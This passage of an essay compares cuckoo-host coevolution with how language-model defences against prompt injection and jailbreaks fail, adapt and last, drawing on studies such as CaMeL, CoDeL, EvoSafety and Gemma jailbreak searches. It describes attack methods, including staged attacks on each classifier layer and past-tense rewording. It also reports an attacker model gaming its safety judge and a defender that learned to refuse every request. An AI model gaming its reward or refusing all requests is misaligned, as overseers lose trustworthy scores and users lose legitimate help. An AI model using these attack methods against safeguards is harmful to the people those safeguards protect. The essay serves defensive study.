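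A developer can also make the mistake of omitting later defences because an early one did well in testing. A filter that stops 99% of a fixed collection of attacks may still do poorly against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences show, so a second check may add more protection than the filter's test result suggests.

### Whether layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers, and each lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three rely on the same cue, an attack that fakes it may pass every layer, and the combined rate may be as high as 10%, the same as with one layer.

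Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. Imagine that 1% of attacks fake a cue that all three layers rely on, and always get through. The layers judge the remaining attacks independently, and each lets through about 9.1%, so each layer's overall rate is still 10%. The combined rate is then about 1.1%, nearly 11 times the 0.1% a developer would get by multiplying the three rates.

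An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If each has a 1.1% chance, about 64 attempts give a 50% chance. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block almost 3%.

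An attacker may not have to beat all the layers at once. If the system reveals which layer stopped an attempt, and the attacker can combine separate solutions in one text, each layer takes about ten attempts on average, so getting past three layers takes about 30 attempts instead of 1,000.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a staged attack of this kind in *STACK*, against a language model with one classifier screening requests and another screening replies. Conventional jailbreaks never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. The staged attack, which combined separately developed ways past each component, succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% when the attackers had to develop it on a stand-in system. An operator can make such attacks harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, though differences in timing or wording may still reveal the layer.

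Layers of defence are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence. Host birds can detect a cuckoo by the adult's plumage, the pattern of its egg or the presence of a lone chick, and a perfectly matched egg doesn't help the chick avoid detection later. By contrast, an input filter, a trained model and an output filter may all be language models that learned from similar examples of attacks, so text in an authoritative style could mislead all of them. A program that checks whether a payment is going to an approved account uses evidence that the style of a web page can't affect.

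### Tolerance

Biologists distinguish resistance, which makes a successful attack less likely, from tolerance, which reduces the harm from an attack that has succeeded. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* (2017) points out that tolerance helps the host without necessarily hurting the parasite. Tolerance also doesn't require the host to tell the parasite from its own young.

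Magpies tolerate great spotted cuckoos by laying large clutches. The female cuckoo usually damages some of the magpie's eggs when she lays, but her chick grows up alongside the magpie's young instead of evicting them. Feeney and colleagues report that parasitised magpies with larger clutches raise more of their own young. Hosts of the brown-headed cowbird seem to have evolved in the opposite direction. Those with a longer history of parasitism lay smaller clutches and make more breeding attempts, so they lose less when a cowbird finds one nest. The chicks of cowbird hosts also tend to grow faster and leave the nest sooner, which may be another form of tolerance.

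Tolerance is most useful when part of the brood can survive alongside the parasite, or when rejecting the parasite is difficult or risky. A larger clutch would not help a reed warbler, because the cuckoo chick throws out every egg. Such a host can limit its losses only by spreading its eggs over several nests or by breeding again. Tolerance also uses a host's resources in advance, since a magpie that lays extra eggs does so whether or not a cuckoo comes.

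The average loss from an attack is the probability that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it does if it succeeds. For example, if attacks fool one purchasing agent 1% of the time and it can spend $10,000, an attack costs its owner at most $100 on average. If attacks fool another agent 10% of the time but it can spend only $50, the average cost is at most $5. The second agent is safer to deploy, even though it is easier to fool, provided the spending limit applies to all its purchases together rather than to each one. The calculation works less well for secrets, since a single leaked password may be enough to do all the damage.

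### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The simplest way to limit damage is least privilege, the computer security principle that a program should get only the access its task requires. An agent without a means of payment could not have bought the fake licence key. In October 2025 Meta proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. The agents that paid the scammers had all three.

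Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a form of least privilege in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted commands. Before reading any outside material, the model chose which tools the user's task would need, and the software disabled the rest. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate from roughly half to about 7%, without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The method can't stop attacks that need only the tools required for the task, which made up 17% of the test cases. It also works only when the model can predict at the start which tools the task will need.

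*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar gap in sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and network connections. If the sandbox permits email, a planted command can still make the agent send confidential data out in a plausible message. The sandbox checks whether the agent may send email, but not whether these contents should go to this address.

A system can instead ask the user to approve risky steps. The user knows what they want, but people who receive many requests may start approving them without reading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The user may also rely on the same cue as the model. Someone who believes the fake documentation is genuine will probably approve the $3 payment, so a confirmation request should show evidence from elsewhere, such as who owns the account.

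*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates an agent's plan from untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the two items. A command planted in the notes may change what the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

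Planted text could still change the data, for example by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, ordinary software checks these records against a security policy, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the planted text is. If a confidential document is about to be sent to an address from notes that an outsider could edit, the software can block the message or ask the user.

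CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The proof guarantees only that CaMeL blocks actions that break its security policy, so the protection depends on a good policy. An attacker can still make a summary wrong by planting false statements in the source document, because producing a summary breaks no rule. CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds while working.

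*Operationalizing CaMeL* also raises a concern about the restricted version of Python in which the first model writes its plans. Features such as variables whose type can change make it hard to analyse a program fully before running it, and therefore hard to guarantee where information can flow. The paper points to languages that enforce rules about information flow before a program runs. It still describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they use, because the protection is outside the model.

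*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) compares several such designs by how much freedom they leave the agent. At one extreme, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in those results can't influence it. This agent could direct a customer to the right form but couldn't answer a question about what an email says. Designs that let the model read outside text can handle more tasks, but they have to restrict what it can do afterwards.

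OpenAI has also come to treat some successful attacks as inevitable. In December 2025, writing about the agent in its Atlas browser, the company said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams aimed at people. It had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses. In one demonstration, a planted email caused an agent to send the user's resignation instead of the out-of-office reply it was supposed to write. OpenAI advised users to limit the agent's access to logged-in accounts and to check its confirmation requests carefully.

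In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should design agents so that manipulation does limited harm even when it succeeds. One of its measures checks whether an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the transmission. OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in presenting the remaining risk as manageable, but it is also conceding that its training and filters do not stop every attack.

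Like marked input, these designs do little against jailbreaks, because they treat the user's request as trusted. Restricting tools doesn't prevent harm that lies in the text of a reply, so there the developer has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters for requests and replies.

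## How long defences last

A defence may fail because attackers find a way past it, or disappear because its drawbacks come to outweigh its benefits. Biologists distinguish four ways in which a contest between hosts and parasites can develop. In escalation, both sides keep improving in the same direction, as when hosts get better at spotting foreign eggs and parasites' eggs come to match the hosts' more closely. In cycling, or fluctuating selection, both sides keep changing but neither improves overall. Once a defence becomes common, attackers that can beat it spread and make it less useful. Other defences then replace it, those attackers lose their advantage, and the first defence can work again. In a stable balance, neither side changes because the drawbacks of any further improvement would outweigh the benefits. Finally, one side may lag because it lacks the time, variation or incentive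 to respond.

The success rate of attacks isn't enough to tell whether attackers and defenders are both still improving or have reached a stable balance. If both sides improve at the same pace, the rate may stay level, just as it would in a stable balance. A better test is to match attackers from one time against defenders from another.

| Outcome | Old attacks on current defenders | Current attacks on old defenders |
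|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Usually fail | Usually succeed |
| Cycling | Recent ones fail, but older ones may work again | Succeed or fail depending on the point in the cycle |
| Stable balance | Succeed as often as current attacks | Succeed as often as on current defenders |
| Defender lags | Work as well as ever, though current attacks work better | Succeed as often as on current defenders |
| Attacker lags | Usually fail, as do current attacks | Succeed as often as old attacks did |

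Microbiologists can run this test by reviving frozen samples, and AI developers by keeping old versions of a model. Researchers who study birds usually have to compare populations with different histories instead.

### Unequal stakes

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs explained in 1979 why one side may lag in an evolutionary arms race. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. They called this the life-dinner principle. They also described a rare-enemy effect, in which a rare parasite has little influence on its hosts' evolution even though the hosts have a large influence on its own. For example, all of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled their hosts, but many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo.

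An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose hosts accept 80% of cuckoo eggs, cuckoos lay in 6% of nests, and each cuckoo that hatches destroys the host's whole brood. A mutation that lowers a host's acceptance rate to 60% saves the brood in a fifth of parasitised nests. Hosts with the mutation raise only about 1.3% more young on average, even if they never reject their own eggs by mistake. Cuckoos facing these hosts lose a quarter of their offspring, so selection on the cuckoo is about 20 times as strong as selection on the host. If cuckoos laid in 30% of nests, the mutation would increase the number of young a host raises by about 8%.

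A parasite under stronger selection can still lose, because it also needs suitable mutations. African cuckoos are under strong selection to get past the signatures on drongo eggs, yet drongos still reject most cuckoo eggs.

### Defences after the threat declines

Hosts can give up a defence within a few decades when cuckoos become scarce. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in England in 1985 and 1% in 2012. Over the same period, the share of warbler pairs that mobbed a dummy cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%, and the share that rejected a poorly matched fake egg fell from 61% to 11%. The warblers' response to other nest enemies did not change, so they had not become less defensive in general.

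The acceptance threshold predicts this decline, since trying to reject eggs does a warbler more harm than good when cuckoos are rare. The warblers probably changed without evolving. Thorogood and Davies found that the risk of parasitism while a pair was laying predicted how strongly the pair defended itself, which suggests that individual birds adjust to the danger around them. In that case, the defence could return quickly if the cuckoos did, although a study of a decline can't show this.

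A bird can't adjust the pattern of its eggs in the same way, so signatures change more slowly. In David Lahti's 2005 study, village weavers' eggs had lost some of their variety away from cuckoos, more than a century after the birds were introduced to Mauritius and Hispaniola. Signatures and the rejection of foreign eggs can also change at different rates. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that in one cuckoo host breeding without cuckoos, egg colour variation had changed but rejection had not. This is probably because a female's egg colours affect every clutch she lays, whereas the ability to reject a foreign egg has little effect until one appears, provided she rarely rejects her own eggs by mistake.

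A population that lacks a defence may never have had it. Vinous-throated parrotbills lay both blue and white eggs in Korea, where cuckoos parasitise them, but only blue eggs in Taiwan, where there are no cuckoos. *Coevolution in Action* suggests that blue was the original colour and that white eggs evolved under parasitism, because the six most closely related species all lay blue eggs.

Common blackbirds still have a strong defence against cuckoos, which hardly ever lay eggs in blackbird nests. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2016), in *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula*, put model eggs in 104 nests. The birds threw out 80–100% of the eggs that looked like another species' and at most 13% of those that looked like a blackbird's. They attacked a dummy cuckoo in 45.7% of trials and a dummy blackbird in 17.1%. Ruiz-Raya and colleagues conclude that the defence evolved against cuckoos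 in the past and has survived because it does blackbirds very little harm. It may also be why cuckoos now leave them alone.

*Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* suggests a rival explanation, that birds may have evolved egg rejection because females of their own species sometimes lay in their nests. Rejecting cuckoo eggs would then be a by-product. The blackbirds' behaviour counts against this, because they touched blackbird-like eggs no more than their own and seemed not to notice them. But the evidence that cuckoos once parasitised blackbirds is also indirect. No known lineage of cuckoos specialises in thrushes, the family that includes blackbirds, and museum egg collections cover only a few centuries. So nobody knows how long blackbirds have kept their defence without needing it.

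How long hosts keep a defence also affects what parasites can do. In 2001 the biologist Stephen Rothstein described two possibilities. If hosts soon lose their defences, a parasite can move to another species and later return to the first, in a cycle, but if hosts keep their defences, the parasite runs out of easy hosts. Rothstein thought hosts keep them for a long time, because some birds with little or no current parasitism still reject nearly all foreign eggs. The reed warblers fit the first possibility and the blackbirds fit the second. The difference probably depends on how much the defence harms hosts when there are no parasites. That harm is greater for reed warblers than for blackbirds.

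### From escalation to cycling

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch one pattern replace another, as Hall and colleagues did in an experiment published in 2011. They let a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolve together with a virus and tested samples from different times against each other. At first the contest escalated, with later bacteria able to resist a wider range of viruses and later viruses able to infect a wider range of bacteria. The escalation then slowed and gave way to cycling. The likely explanation is that resisting or infecting everything increasingly reduces the ability to survive and reproduce, so bacteria eventually do better by resisting only the viruses around them, which leaves them vulnerable to types that are absent at the time.

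Competing computer programs can also beat one another in cycles. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a new program evolved to beat earlier winners. The researchers counted a cycle whenever one program beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Cycles fell by 77% when each new program trained against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest.

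Programs that evolved against a single human-written program also learned narrow skills. As a group, they could beat or tie with 96.3% of 294 human-written programs, but the average member managed only 27.9%. Over many rounds, programs improved against opponents they had never met, even when they trained only against the latest winner, so cycling and general improvement can happen together. These were game programs, not safeguards on a language model, but a defender that trains only against its newest opponent may likewise become vulnerable to an old one.

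### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers can train a model against an automated attacker that also adapts. Yang, Ou and colleagues did this for prompt injection in *CODEL* (2026). They first showed that existing defences were fragile by rewriting 48 standard attacks so that the agent would continue its task for several steps before doing what the attacker wanted. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the target tool the same, but the success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a filter called TSGuard.

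In CoDeL, the attacker searches for injections that still work, preferring those that take effect late. The defender, a 7-billion-parameter model, then receives rewards for resisting them and completing the user's task. The two steps alternate for ten rounds. Yang and colleagues also ran the process with one side frozen.

| Which side changed | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
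|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender that faced fixed attacks learned to resist only those attacks, even though it seems to have done best. Most of its improvement came in the first three rounds, and it learned little more from the attacks after that. In a final test on the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against this defender and 4.2% of the time against the one whose opponent had kept changing.

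The attacker could find good attacks, since it succeeded 66.2% of the time against a fixed defender, but when both sides changed, it couldn't find them as fast as the defender learned. Its search also kept a record of what had worked against earlier versions of the defender, which may have misdirected it. The 3.2% success rate therefore measures how well the defender coped with this attacker at this pace, and is weak evidence of how many attacks remained to be found.

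Yang and colleagues also tested the finished defender on two sets of attacks that other researchers had designed to adapt to a model's defences. These attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, roughly two and a half to four times as often as the training attacker in the last round. They succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign, at 18.9% and 17.5%. Both sets use tasks from the benchmark on which the defender had trained, so unfamiliar tasks might reveal further weaknesses.

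### A training partner and an outsider

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to jailbreaks in two rounds. Their attacker was a reasoning model that started with strategies from ten research papers and then learned from its own successes and failures. They also tested its attacks on LAT, a model they had not used in training. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts worked.

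| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round one | Defender after round two | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | Not tested | Not tested | 39% |
| After round one | 73% | 4% | Not tested | 57% |
| After round two | Not tested | 9% | 7% | 60% |

LAT stayed the same, so the results against it show whether the attacker improved. The attacker's success rate against LAT rose from 39% to 60%, even though it was doing much worse against its training partner. Both sides were improving, but the defender improved faster. Without results for the missing combinations of attacker and defender, we can't tell whether the newest attacker had lost the ability to beat the original defender, as it might in a cycle.

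The successful strategies also changed. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about 25% of successes against the original defender but less than 5% against the next version, where abstract technical language and indirect questions became the most common approaches. There were far fewer successes against the next version, so these approaches had not necessarily become more effective. The new training may have reduced their success less than it reduced that of role-play.

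The defender did worse against an attack from outside the training process. Wang and colleagues tested it with a published jailbreak method that its training partner, the attacker, had not studied. The method succeeded every time against the original defender, 96% of the time after round one and 38% after round two, even though the defender was already stopping nearly all of its partner's attacks after round one. These rates depend on how success is defined. They come from a simple rule for checking replies, whereas a language-model judge concluded that the original defender had already resisted most of the jailbreak attacks.

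### Keeping old defences while learning new ones

A model can lose an old ability when it trains on something new, which researchers call forgetting. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid it by training each new defender from the original model instead of the latest version. Another option is to keep training against former opponents, as in the Core War experiment.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept earlier versions of both the attacker and the defender when training agents to resist prompt injection. Old attackers test whether the defender still resists their methods, and old defenders give the attacker more varied behaviour to learn from. In the evaluation, the attacker could revise its injections during a task after seeing how the agent responded.

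| Training of the defender | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Fixed attacks only | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% |
| Current and former opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, then examples from stronger models | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A developer who tested only with fixed attacks would have seen little difference between the three middle rows. Under adaptive attacks, co-training gave a modest benefit and former opponents added a small one, but the attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The largest improvement came afterwards, when the researchers had two stronger models attempt tasks under attack and trained the defender to copy the runs in which those models stayed safe and finished the task.

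The final rate of 0.2% is impressive, but it comes from an attacker that did not train against the finished defender. The attacker could change its text within a task, but its skills stayed fixed. The broken defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also looked strong until somebody designed a new attack for each one. In the Go experiments, new opponents kept finding versions of the same weakness. A fairer test of durability would freeze the finished defender and give a new attacker plenty of time to train against it.

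Defenders can also store past attacks outside the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, describe a system called EvoSafety. For each request, a small helper model looks up similar past attacks and writes a safety note, which the main model reads before the request. When new kinds of jailbreak appeared, training the helper further reduced their success rate against a 70-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 2.3%. The success rate of two familiar kinds stayed just under 4%, so in this test the helper did not forget what it had learned.

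### Attackers that learn to fool the evaluator

The automatic judge that scores attacks during co-training can have learned proxies of its own. In EvoSafety, the attacker earned a reward when a safety classifier labelled the main model's reply as unsafe. Without a further check, the attacker's reward kept rising during training while its prompts had less and less to do with the harmful requests it was supposed to make. In one case, it was supposed to request somebody's social security number, but the classifier gave it a high reward for a prompt that contained only rules for formatting the reply.

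On a graph, this would look like an attacker getting stronger. If the defender then trained on such prompts, it would learn to resist harmless text, and its apparent progress would mean little. The researchers reduced the problem by rewarding the attacker only if its prompt stayed close in meaning to the original request. The finished attacker's average success rate was 92.8% when judged by the classifier and 86.3% when judged by a different language model, so most of its success was not specific to the judge it had trained with.

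The defender can also exploit its reward. When it trained only on harmful requests, it learned to make the main model refuse every request. The researchers had to add ordinary questions to the training and reward correct answers. Low attack success is therefore evidence of a durable defence only if the model also remains useful.

### Successive generations of a model

New releases are not always harder to attack than old ones. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same evolutionary search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search applied different disguises and encodings to harmful requests from a standard collection and kept the best attack of each kind. An attack counted only if a language-model judge classified the reply as harmful. Mitra also tried the requests without any disguise.

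| Model | Evolved attacks | Undisguised requests | Evolved attacks on cybercrime | Evolved attacks on misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 resisted attacks less well than its predecessor, especially on misinformation. Gemma 4 was the most resistant overall. Attacks in the cybercrime category almost stopped working against it, but more than half of those in the misinformation category still succeeded. Gemma 3 was the first in the family to process images, and Mitra suggests that this may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 can also process images, so this ability alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. Other changes in the training data or methods could equally explain Gemma 3's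 result.

The pattern is tentative. Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but Mitra ran the search only three times per model, which is too few to rule out chance by the usual standard. A larger judge checked 46 replies that the first judge had labelled harmful and gave only 34 of them the same label. The models also increased in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

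Mitra then replayed each generation's attacks against the other three. They succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, no better overall than undisguised requests. Escalation could explain why old attacks failed on new models, but not why new attacks also failed on old ones. Each generation seems to have had its own weaknesses. This gives developers little security, because an attacker can run the search again after each release. Even against Gemma 4, attacks from a new search succeeded more than twice as often as undisguised requests.

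### The effort needed to break a safeguard

Another way to judge a defence is to measure how much work an expert needs to defeat it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, and focused on biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new method.

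Both searches succeeded, as had the institute's searches on every other system it had tested. Seven hours is how long one expert team took to find the jailbreak, not how long the defence will last in use. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes and use it until the developer notices and fixes the problem. The extra effort still matters for less skilled attackers, since the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own team.

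The improvement did not extend to all systems or all subjects. The AI Security Institute found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to break than those against biological misuse, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely known jailbreaks. More capable models were hardly more robust, with scores on a standard science test accounting for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer put into its defences.

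The differences between developers remained large in July 2026, when FAR.AI tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

A defence also lasts longer if the developer can repair it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or retrain the model after someone reports a jailbreak. But if the company has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Those people can also switch off any external filters and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

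## Do lessons from hosts and parasites hold for language models?

The argument for applying research on cuckoos to language models is that hosts and models are alike in three ways. Both act on cues favoured by a selection process, natural selection for hosts and training for models. Both face opponents that use feedback to adapt. Both also lose something when they reject the real thing, such as a host's own egg or a legitimate request to a model. On this argument, what biologists know about hosts' defences predicts which defences will work for models, what drawbacks they will have and how long they will last.

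The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because birds and models could share all these properties and still differ in some other way that matters. How far it holds depends on the prediction. For example, a difference in speed affects how long a defence lasts, but not whether two filters that rely on the same cue fail together.

### Training and natural selection

Supporters of drawing lessons from biology point out that an animal can't learn from the number of descendants it will leave, because that information comes too late or never. So selection has favoured brains that find more immediate things rewarding, such as food. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited a fixed network for judging situations and a second network that chose actions and learned from those judgements. Learning made creatures with bad inherited judgement better at harmful things,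 such as approaching predators. Supporters also suggest that animals have many separate drives because other animals could too easily manipulate a brain that pursued one general measure of success.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Pope disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while methods of controlling them stop working, much as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had produced. He estimates that a human brain takes about 1.2 billion learning steps in a generation, while evolution takes one. Death erased nearly everything a brain had learned until culture let people pass some of it on. AI developers don't train systems in this wasteful way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

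Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to prevent explosions, but they can learn nothing from this one because their cars would explode for different reasons. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the mechanism is rarely identical. Pope replies that two situations can look alike and still have such different causes that we can learn nothing about one from the other.

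Pope's standard is useful here because it depends on whether the mechanism is the same. Researchers have tested the mechanism behind the exploitation of cues directly in models. When Ye and colleagues changed only the style of forged reasoning, for example, most of the attacks stopped working. The claim that outsiders can exploit learned proxies therefore doesn't depend on evidence from birds. That evidence is useful for predicting how defences will fare, but each prediction needs to be checked separately to see whether the same causes are at work in models.

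Pope also objects that people in modern cities are not like a model that finished training in one environment and then moved to another, because each person learns from modern life. This objection applies less well to a warbler that feeds a cuckoo, which is closer to a finished model, at least if the warbler inherits its response to begging and doesn't revise it after being fooled.

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* gives both sides of the wider dispute. Its optimist argues that developers can correct a model on billions of examples, whereas evolution selects only on which genes spread. Its pessimist answers that selection often produces something the selector didn't want. For example, breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in their coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen this.

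Training is more precise than evolution because it gives more feedback, but that feedback can correct a proxy only if some of it covers cases where the cue and the goal differ. The simulated mouse learned to run to the corner because its training included no such cases.

Borrowing from biology can also bring in doubtful assumptions. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulated population of AI models in which each belief had a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores left more copies. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, with high scores but negative value, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of those in the final population. Part of this rise may come from the measure, which also counts mildly harmful beliefs from the other groups. Deception fell significantly,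 without hurting test scores, only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed and new beliefs could appear by mutation. These results depend on the assumption that models spread according to their test scores, which the simulation does not test.

### The speed of each side

A new defence spreads slowly among birds. The hypothetical mutation described earlier, which lets a host raise 1.3% more young, would take about 700 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99% if offspring inherit it from one parent. A developer, by contrast, can take less than a day to put a new filter in front of every copy of a model it runs, and can prepare for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

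*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can train a model against attacks only if they know what changes an attacker might make to an input. Nobody can list these changes in advance for language. The paper compares the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers then find new ones.

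Attackers also adapt much faster than cuckoos. A cuckoo that lays better-matched eggs can pass that trait only to her descendants, but attackers can practise in private on open models and share a jailbreak online within hours.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

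Adversaries and developers both adapt through feedback, as the argument requires, but over hours or months instead of generations. Developers may therefore learn something from the order of events in a contest between hosts and parasites, but not from its timing.

### Eggshells and sentences

Spottiswoode and Stevens used ten measurements to describe how eggs differ. If a bird could distinguish ten levels of each measurement, it could recognise ten billion kinds of egg. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms. Most of these are nonsense, but an attacker can still express the same command in an enormous number of ways.

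Even a simple rewording can help an attacker. Zaremba and colleagues attacked two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with similar requests. This worked less than 5% of the time on a set of harmful requests, but up to 25% of the time when the researchers put the requests in the past tense. Some of the reworded requests were ambiguous enough that answering them might not have broken the rules.

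An attacker's success depends on how many texts fool the model and how easily the attacker can find one, not just on how many texts are possible. Still, the number of possible texts makes hosts' success at recognising fake eggs weak evidence that a filter will recognise fake text. This objection matters little for defences that limit damage, since a $50 spending limit works the same way however many ways there are to ask for money.

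### Who suffers the losses

A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, so selection favours warblers that avoid raising cuckoos. When an agent obeys a planted command, its user loses money or data, and the developer suffers only if the user complains, leaves or sues. The user may not notice the attack. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it.

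The acceptance threshold still identifies which errors are worth risking when harm to everyone affected is counted, but a developer may choose a different threshold. In the earlier example of a filter for rare attacks, blocking was worthwhile if a missed attack did more than about 105 times as much harm as a false refusal. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm from attacks, but all of the harm from annoying its customers with false refusals, would block only if an attack did more than about 1,050 times as much harm, which would make its filter too lenient for everyone else.

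Developers do invest in defences where they see enough reason to. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting against biological misuse. Knowing what a developer stands to lose therefore helps predict how well its model will resist attacks.

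### Hosts that survived

Biologists can study only the hosts that still exist, so they may overestimate how often hosts evolve defences. Suppose 50 of 100 host populations evolve a defence, and 90% of those survive, compared with 20% of the others. Researchers who later counted the survivors would find a defence in 45 of 55 populations, or 82%, although only half of the original populations evolved one.

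This bias is probably small for hosts under light attack. Across Britain, cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests, and reed warblers could survive that without any defence. The bias could be large where parasites take over many nests. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a parasite may abandon a host whose defence works very well, as cuckoos may have done with blackbirds. Biologists who studied only current hosts would then miss some of the best defences.

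Evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether easy or hard, so the many populations that died out don't show that an engineer would find it hard to design good defences. This weakens another warning from supporters of borrowing from biology, who argue from those extinctions that developers can't tolerate so many failures while looking for good defences.

### Whether larger models learn the intended goal

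Another objection is that although current models rely on faulty cues, more capable ones will learn the intended goal itself. Such a model might work out who wrote each part of its input and what its designers would want. If so, the comparison with birds would soon be out of date, because warblers don't become more intelligent each year as models do.

A model that can learn the intended goal may still learn a cue instead, because training may not distinguish the two. A capable model may also recognise an attack and still obey it, as the models that Dong and colleagues probed often did. Experiments are needed to determine whether capability helps in practice.

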